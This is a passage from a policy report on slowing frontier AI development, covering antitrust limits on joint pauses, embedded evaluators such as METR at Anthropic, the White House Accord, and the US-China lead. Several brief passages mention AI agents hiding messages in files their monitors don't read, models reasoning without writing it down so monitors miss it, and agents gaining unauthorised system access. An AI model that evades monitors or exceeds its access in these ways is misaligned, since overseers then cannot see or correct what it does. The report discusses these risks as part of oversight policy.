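Anthropic's 14-day wait, unlike the other measures, recurs with every model that advances the frontier, so it is a small but lasting reduction in pace. OpenAI's rule about evidence before a large training run could have the same effect if the company applies it to each new run and the evidence takes time to gather.

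So far, delays have taken away less progress than faster development has added. METR found that Anthropic was working at roughly twice its old speed. At that speed, a company that stopped for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, according to Tech Trenches, and even at 1.3 the company would make about 60 weeks' worth of progress.

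## Whether rivals may agree to slow, and who could check

A company that slows down alone keeps losing ground to its rivals, so a lasting slowdown probably requires several companies to slow down together. Each might agree if it trusted the others to do the same. But in the United States, rivals that agree to hold back their products can break competition law, even if they do it for safety. They would also need a way to check that everyone kept the agreement.

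### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. The section applies only to agreements, so a company that postpones its own training run does not break it, even if a rival independently does the same a week later. But if the two companies agree to delay, they may break it, even if they write nothing down.

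Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, or automatically illegal. The usual examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, share out customers or limit output, and a court that finds one does not ask whether the companies meant well. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by their effect on competition. A challenger must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by allowing a product that none of them could offer alone. They can still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have done as much.

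The Justice Department can prosecute clear antitrust violations as crimes, and customers can sue for three times what they lost. If a court decided that a joint delay had cost customers $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion, and the customers could collect all of it from any one company.

Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss fees with a client who had not yet chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Courts applying the rule of reason consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition. They cannot accept the claim that competition itself is harmful, which the engineers would have to make to Congress.

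The argument for joint pacing is much the same, but concerns speed instead of price. An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the engineers' case arguably stops agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. The expert also feared that if agencies considered safety, companies would soon ask them to weigh other social goals too. Developers would do better to argue that a measure improves competition, which is easier for some measures than for others.

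### Three agreements

If a developer finds that its agents hide messages in files its monitors don't read, it can probably lawfully tell a rival how to detect this. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, their statement concerned technical details such as threat signatures, not prices, output or strategic plans. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The antitrust risk begins if the first developer adds that the repair will delay its next model until March, because its rival then knows it can take its time.

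A common safety test is riskier, but a court would probably judge it under the rule of reason. The developers could argue that customers cannot easily tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and that a shared test lets companies compete on safety. A test that open-weight models were bound to fail could cause trouble, because it could resemble an earlier attempt to exclude a rival product. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and the Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their conduct. The risk also grows if developers promise one another not to release a model that fails, as a shared version of Pachocki's thresholds might require. If a regulator set the test instead, the companies would not be agreeing on anything. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,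 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of roughly the kind Hassabis proposed.

Fixing a joint schedule is the most legally dangerous kind of agreement. Suppose two developers that would each release three frontier models a year agree to release two. Customers get four new models instead of six, and each company can sell a model for six months instead of four without worrying that the other will release a better one sooner. Both may profit from the delay even if it makes nobody safer, so a court would have reason to doubt their motives. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the biggest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls and install them only on a shared date. The carmakers settled without a trial.

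A judge might still hesitate to condemn a joint training pause automatically, because courts usually reserve that treatment for familiar practices. But under the rule of reason, the developers would have to explain how slowing down together helped competition, and the engineers' case makes that hard.

### Plans for coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a test result, instead of a date, triggers a pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. They then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

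The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes the developers pause. The last column gives the likely antitrust risk under the rules above.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, if each decides for itself |
| Agreement | A joint promise to pause under stated conditions | High |
| Single auditor | A joint promise to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | High |
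| Law | A legal duty to test and pause | Low, because companies are obeying the law |

The step most exposed to antitrust challenge is the one in which the other developers stop, because it most resembles an agreement to limit output. A developer whose own model passed every test would be holding back because a competitor's had failed. That makes sense if the two models are similar and the one that passed is likely to develop the same capability next month. Alaga and Schuett recognised antitrust law as one of the main obstacles to their scheme.

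A single auditor would not remove the problem, since the rivals would still have promised one another to stop. But it could reduce how much they learn about each other, because the auditor could report that a model had failed without revealing when its developer had planned to release it. A pause that depends on a test is also easier to defend than a fixed schedule, because it lasts only as long as the danger does. A court is therefore less likely to find that a milder agreement would have been enough.

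The pauses of 2026 came closest to the voluntary version, but they lacked its most important step, which is for rivals to slow down too. When OpenAI stopped most of its training in September, its rivals continued theirs.

### The request for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination useful for pacing were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But his second step also includes limits on the rate of progress, and a waiver for safety conversations would not obviously let companies agree on those limits.

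Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. In his view, they were asking for barriers to keep out challengers. He gave this as his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and said that Trump would set federal policy on AI. A month earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had cited near-weekly releases by the leading developers as evidence of healthy competition. A joint slowdown would remove some of that evidence. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to letting a few companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

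Altman had already said that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before working to show that it could manage the risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, added that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing or halting development.

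Altman and Amodei could therefore both be right. Under existing law, a company can improve its own safeguards and discuss them with rivals, but it probably cannot agree with them on how fast to develop AI. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any laboratory that has a concern. Neither said that rivals may agree to slow down, and Mondaq expects a coordinated slowdown to raise greater concerns than each company setting its own pace.

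In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, so some companies seem to have wanted more than permission to talk.

The bill senators have discussed is much narrower. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the contents of that bill at the start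 of December, so the exemption could still be removed. Even if the exemption became law, it would cover the first of the three agreements above and leave the third as risky as before.

The other option is agency guidance, which the Justice Department was reportedly considering updating in September. A company can also describe a plan to the department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In November, most of the experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One said industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the leading developers had already proved they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe, and preferred regulation in advance. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own panel, so the answers do not measure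 opinion among antitrust lawyers generally.

An agency can promise in its guidance not to sue, but it cannot create an exemption from antitrust law. Customers and state governments could still sue for triple damages, though a judge might find the guidance persuasive. Congress has sometimes granted partial protection. Under a 1984 law, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can be sued only for the actual harm, not for triple damages.

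Rivals may, however, lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since 1961. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a slowdown that they could not arrange among themselves without antitrust risk.

### What an evaluator could check

A legal agreement or a law would still need someone to confirm that companies were complying. An embedded evaluator, for example, might have seen the original date of Anthropic's postponed training run, which outsiders could not see. Amodei calls such evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable.

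How much they could verify would depend on the promise.

| Promise | What an evaluator could examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining before January | Chip use and training records | The company may call an early run an experiment |
| No research use of a new model for 14 days | Records of who used the model, and for what | Permitted safety work can resemble other research |
| No training until the safety case is good enough | The evidence, and staff who doubt it | Someone must decide what is good enough |

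The first promise is the easiest to check because a large training run uses so many chips. An honest evaluator and an honest company could disagree about whether the last promise was kept.

Amodei's model for this is bank supervision. US regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, which have to admit them. The examiners read internal records, question staff and follow problems over months. If they find a weakness, they can demand a correction, and the regulator can issue a binding order if the bank refuses. Much of this work is confidential, so the public may not learn what the examiners knew.

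Even with those powers, supervision can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Supervisors had seen important weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. AI evaluators, who cannot order developers to do anything, could easily find weaknesses and also fail to get them fixed in time.

### METR inside Anthropic

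On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

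This goes further than METR's earlier work with Anthropic. For a 2025 review, the company gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An evaluator working that way has to know what to ask for, while someone with an employee's access can come across a problem that nobody thought to mention.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. If METR said a redaction was unjustified, readers could not tell which of the two was right.

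METR is the only evaluator with such broad access. Anthropic has set up three tiers, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* described:

- In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute.
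- In the third, they have similar publishing rights and access like an employee's.

These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over this to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. METR had also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any limits on its access.

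Mowshowitz still thinks the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised. The exception for model architecture is difficult because rivals could profit from that information, but it can also matter for safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, for example, monitors that read the written reasoning would miss more. METR might notice this from the model's behaviour but be unable to find out why. The companies do have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own this year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

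Others think the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice, and he expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. But John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

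Krell's objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. Suppose Anthropic makes 200 training runs in a quarter and METR can examine 20 of them, chosen at random. METR has a 10% chance of examining any particular run, but if the same fault affects ten runs, it has about a 66% chance of examining at least one of them. A small team could therefore often catch a widespread fault but would usually miss a rare one. It wouldn't need to sample to notice a huge pretraining run, so six people might be enough to check a date but far too few to check that a model is safe. A lack of money may not be keeping the team small, since METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

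An agreement among rivals would need evaluators with similar access at every company, but METR's terms at Anthropic bind only Anthropic. OpenAI has promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas, a looser arrangement.

Several proposals in Congress would give outside checks some legal force. Under the draft bill that Anthropic shared with lawmakers, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each covered developer. They would have to report any imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.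 Senate negotiators considered going further by letting the commerce secretary send in government auditors, as Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported. Representative Lori Trahan was also reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits of recursive self-improvement, which would come closest of the three to checking the pace of development.

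### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
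3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing. An auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", in the words quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as it intended. The auditor reports to the company's board and has no stated right to publish.

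None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories declared that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Zuckerberg had made a similar argument two weeks before, and he called the Accord a significant positive step. The Accord does leave room for a later law, with the words "it may make sense to codify these steps".

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* described METR's access as Anthropic honouring its commitment under the Accord. The access fits the third layer, and goes beyond it by letting METR publish. But Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators 17 days before the signing, so the company would probably have given METR access anyway. Similar access at a signatory that had not already promised it would be better evidence that the Accord changes behaviour.

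The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Such meetings could produce a common test, but discussing release dates at them would be legally risky. In 1940, oil companies that had jointly propped up petrol prices argued before the Supreme Court that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved it. The Court ruled that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorised. Trump's signature on the Accord would probably give AI companies no better protection.

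## Whether China defeats a slowdown elsewhere

Neither an agreement among American companies nor an American law would bind their Chinese rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2026). Speaker Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason. The objection is that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the American lead shrinks, and the risk remains because China builds the dangerous systems instead.

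The objection has three premises:

- The American lead is short compared with the slowdown.
- Chinese developers would advance just as fast without new American models to copy.
- China would refuse to slow down too.

If any one of these is false, some kind of slowdown could still work. The objection also assumes that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, as Amodei believes. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. The answer probably depends on how much each model speeds up work on the next. A small lead could grow into a large one if the speedup is great, but a country that is three months behind for a while may lose little if models improve at a steady rate.

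### How long the lead is

Amodei wrote in September that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Epoch dates models by public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore suggests adding about two months to the lead. The lowest estimate is two to three months, from The Cipher Brief's April opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*.

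The table shows what would remain of each lead if every American developer stopped completely and China kept its pace.

| Lead today | After six weeks | After six months | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (The Cipher Brief) | 1.1 months | China 3.5 months ahead | China 9.5 months ahead |
| 6 months (Amodei, low end) | 4.6 months | Level | China 6 months ahead |
| 7 months (Epoch AI) | 5.6 months | 1 month | China 5 months ahead |
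| 12 months (Amodei, high end) | 10.6 months | 6 months | Level |

A year at half speed would have the same effect as the six-month stop. On Epoch's figure, a six-week stop would use up about a fifth of the lead. Anthropic's postponement reduced the US lead by less than that, because OpenAI and Google kept working. When one company waits, the country's lead shrinks only to that of the next American company.

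A waiting period for the whole industry would reduce the lead by more. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would take 126 days, or about four months, off a seven-month lead, and that a 14-day wait like Anthropic's would take off 37 days.

A lead also gives American companies time to be careful. If they are seven months ahead, they could wait seven months to build their next system without anyone in China building it first. That would delay the system's arrival worldwide. Waiting longer would achieve little, because China could build it by then. The objection therefore holds for long slowdowns that only the United States adopts, but not for short ones.

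The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would therefore require China to join or the lead to grow. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be too few. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

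### What Chinese developers gain by following

The table assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American progress stopped, but some of that pace comes from following American companies. One way to follow is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another. That term also covers the use of published research, stolen secrets, and training data that becomes much cheaper a few months after American laboratories buy it.

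The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated the American lead from computing power. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, that should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch measured, though evidence on distillation is scarce.

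The same figures can be used to estimate how much a limit on computing power would shorten the American lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for about 3.25 months of the 13-month lead. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, the lead would fall to a little under 10 months before accounting for distillation. The starting lead would be about 11 months if the American advantage were only tenfold, the figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on computing power or automated research to shorten the American lead without ending it.

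If American companies stopped altogether, Chinese developers would need about seven months to reach today's American frontier at their present pace, or 13 to 14 months if they could no longer learn from American models. The true figure would lie in between, because they could still learn from the American models already on sale. After reaching that frontier, they would have no leader to learn from and far fewer chips than American companies have. A one-year American stop might therefore leave China a few months ahead or slightly behind. This is a serious risk, but a smaller one than the simple subtraction in the table suggests.

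Delaying public release has a different effect. If American laboratories kept finished models in-house for six more months, Chinese developers would go about six months without new American models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or widen. At first, however, Chinese models would seem to customers to have nearly caught up. ChinaTalk notes that such a delay isn't pacing, since the laboratories would keep developing more capable models.

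How much Chinese companies copy is disputed. Anthropic says one campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. China's Commerce Ministry called similar American accusations groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The number of exchanges shows strong demand for the data, but not how much the data improved a model.

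American companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Coding, the skill most useful for building the next model, is hard to protect because customers can see and record what an agent does when it edits files and runs tests on their computers.

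The claim that Chinese companies advance mainly by copying is hard to reconcile with the claim that they would overtake the United States if it stopped. *America First* points out that the need for global coordination depends on the idea that China might otherwise overtake. If drafting closes half the gap that China would otherwise face, the United States could slow down alone for longer than Bessent's remark implies, though not for years.

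### Export controls alongside talks

Amodei wants democracies to widen their lead over China before they use it to slow down. He asks them to keep it "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he would stop sales of advanced AI chips to China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. He would also restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

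Anthropic made a similar case in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, calling computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models. According to HODL FM, the company suggested that prompt action might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. American companies could stop for a year and still be six months ahead if their lead were 18 months, but with today's lead of seven months, the same stop might put China five months ahead.

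Restrictions on China's access to advanced chips have to work first, and the American government has applied them unevenly. NDTV reported that Trump was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, although Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry. His administration had not taken tougher steps against smuggling through Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies can also rent the best American chips remotely. China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said American data centres also rely on many Chinese components.

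Critics such as The Cipher Brief note that the gap narrowed despite the controls. It might have narrowed faster without them, so this doesn't prove that the controls failed. But it does make a lead of 12 to 24 months look optimistic, particularly if the plan requires that lead soon.

A longer American lead might also help in negotiations. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead to gain time and increase American leverage. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

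Amodei wants talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls", as he wrote in November. These two aims conflict, because if the United States will never loosen the controls, it can't offer to loosen them in return for China's restraint. A shared speed limit would also preserve the American lead, an outcome Salib expects China to refuse. China might accept a shared ceiling on capability more readily, but the Americans would have to give up the lead that Amodei considers essential.

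### How Beijing answered

Two days after the September essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The best-known reply was an editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. KPBS reported that it called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributed the phrase to Xi Jinping, which seems to be a mistake.

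The charge is partly accurate, since Amodei says he wants to contain China's AI development. But he also wants American companies to slow down, which seems inconsistent with trying to preserve what the Global Times called Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University tied Amodei's position to commercial competition from cheap Chinese open models, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. A crackdown on distillation would indeed help Anthropic as well as the United States. Fudan University was less critical and described the company's June proposal fairly neutrally, as a way for leading laboratories to gain time for safety work.

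These replies don't settle whether China would refuse to slow down. Guo and the Global Times were answering a plan that combined a slowdown with export controls, and they attacked the controls, so their replies are weak evidence of how China would respond to a slowdown without export controls. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci thinks Amodei made talks harder by labelling China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He would start from vulnerabilities that both countries recognise.

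Earlier talks give Bessent's premise more support. In 2024, American officials went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation dismissed concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Yet later that year the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. China may therefore accept a limit that binds both sides equally and requires neither to give up much.

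### Four levels of agreement

Amodei does not expect China to accept a slowdown immediately. His September essay described several possible levels of agreement. The table adds what each side would have to check.

| Level | What each side would give up | What the other would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on plainly dangerous uses | Little that either openly wants | Secret programmes that may use few machines |
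| Joint testing | Some secrecy about its models | Whether the tested model is really the best one |
| Limit on self-improvement | Speed of research | What models are doing inside data centres |
| Full pause | New frontier models | Whether all large training runs have stopped |

Before Trump and Xi met in September, Amodei hoped they might ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes him as calling a speed limit a longer-term aim that would be "very difficult" because of military incentives. He thought agreement on a full pause was unlikely.

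A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest agreement for the United States and China to sign, but it may be among the hardest to check. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. That treaty had no inspections, and an AI ban would have the same weakness. The ban could still be worthwhile, because both governments have reason to keep these weapons from terrorists, and each could enforce it on its own companies.

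SALT, Amodei's model for the speed limit, produced a 1972 agreement that froze the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes because satellites could count them. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States and the Soviet Union then put several on each, so their arsenals kept growing.

Computer chips are the closest thing AI has to launchers. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and a data centre for frontier training is hard to hide because it is large and needs a lot of power. There are also few developers to watch. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts about two dozen frontier laboratories in the two countries, most of them tied to the state.

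Satellites can't detect better algorithms, just as they can't detect extra warheads. If a treaty froze each country's stock of chips, but better algorithms each year doubled what a chip could do, the same chips could do eight times as much after three years. The freeze would still slow both countries, but it would not stop capabilities from growing. Counting chips also wouldn't show how each country was using them.

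Cheating might also matter more than it did under SALT. When each side had well over a thousand launchers, ten hidden ones would not have changed whether either could destroy the other. A single hidden training run could matter a lot if the resulting model sped up work on its successors. But if the run gained only a few weeks, the United States and China could tolerate some cheating, as the Americans and Soviets could with missiles. The comparison with SALT is therefore weakest if AI advances quickly, which is the situation Amodei fears most.

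Later missile treaties allowed inspections on the ground. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each country stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. They could check what left the plant without learning how to build a better missile. An inspector checking what an AI model is doing would see much more, which is already a problem for evaluators inside American companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for the strictest level, concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead, but argues that racing towards superintelligence is even riskier.

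According to Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which has advised the US government on AI risk, considers a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The 1972 SALT freeze on launchers suggests a way around this, because Congress approved it by joint resolution, which needs only ordinary majorities. Harris also expects a deadly accident to make Trump demand that China stop, but says nobody yet has the technology to confirm confidently that it has, which is a harder objection to answer.

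### The dialogue and the incident channel

Talks resumed in 2026 after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The American text uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). China's account of the leaders' meeting added that "AI must be kept under human control".

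War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies these as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They don't limit either country's AI development, and they include no way to verify or enforce them. Similar measures in the Cold War aimed to keep misunderstandings from leading to war, which is useful even between countries that are racing each other.

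In November, Bessent said the work had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would be a modest start on joint testing, the second of Amodei's levels. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were still developing the incident channel as of 12 November.

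The United States and China will have to agree on what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Chan expected the threshold to be something more serious, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would have qualified under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's.

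Triolo also said that each government would first need to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. This requirement might be the most useful part for a later slowdown, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies' models have done cannot credibly tell a rival. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

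## Whether extra time would make AI safer

Even a slowdown that every country joined would be worthwhile only if developers could use the extra time well. Amodei thinks whether they could was always the question about a pause. In his view, the idea "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study. Now, he believes, one or two extra years of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

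The argument for slowing down holds only if capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to make them safe, safety research benefits from more time, and developers use the extra time for that research.

His view of 2023 seems slightly too harsh. That October, Anthropic researchers published a way to split the activity inside a tiny language model into features that people could recognise. By May 2024 they had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, so they had learned something from a weak model that helped them study a stronger one. But they did this without a slowdown, and they could not have learned how a swarm of agents behaves from any model of 2023.

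### How fast capabilities are growing

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

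Part of that judgement rests on an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic might tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

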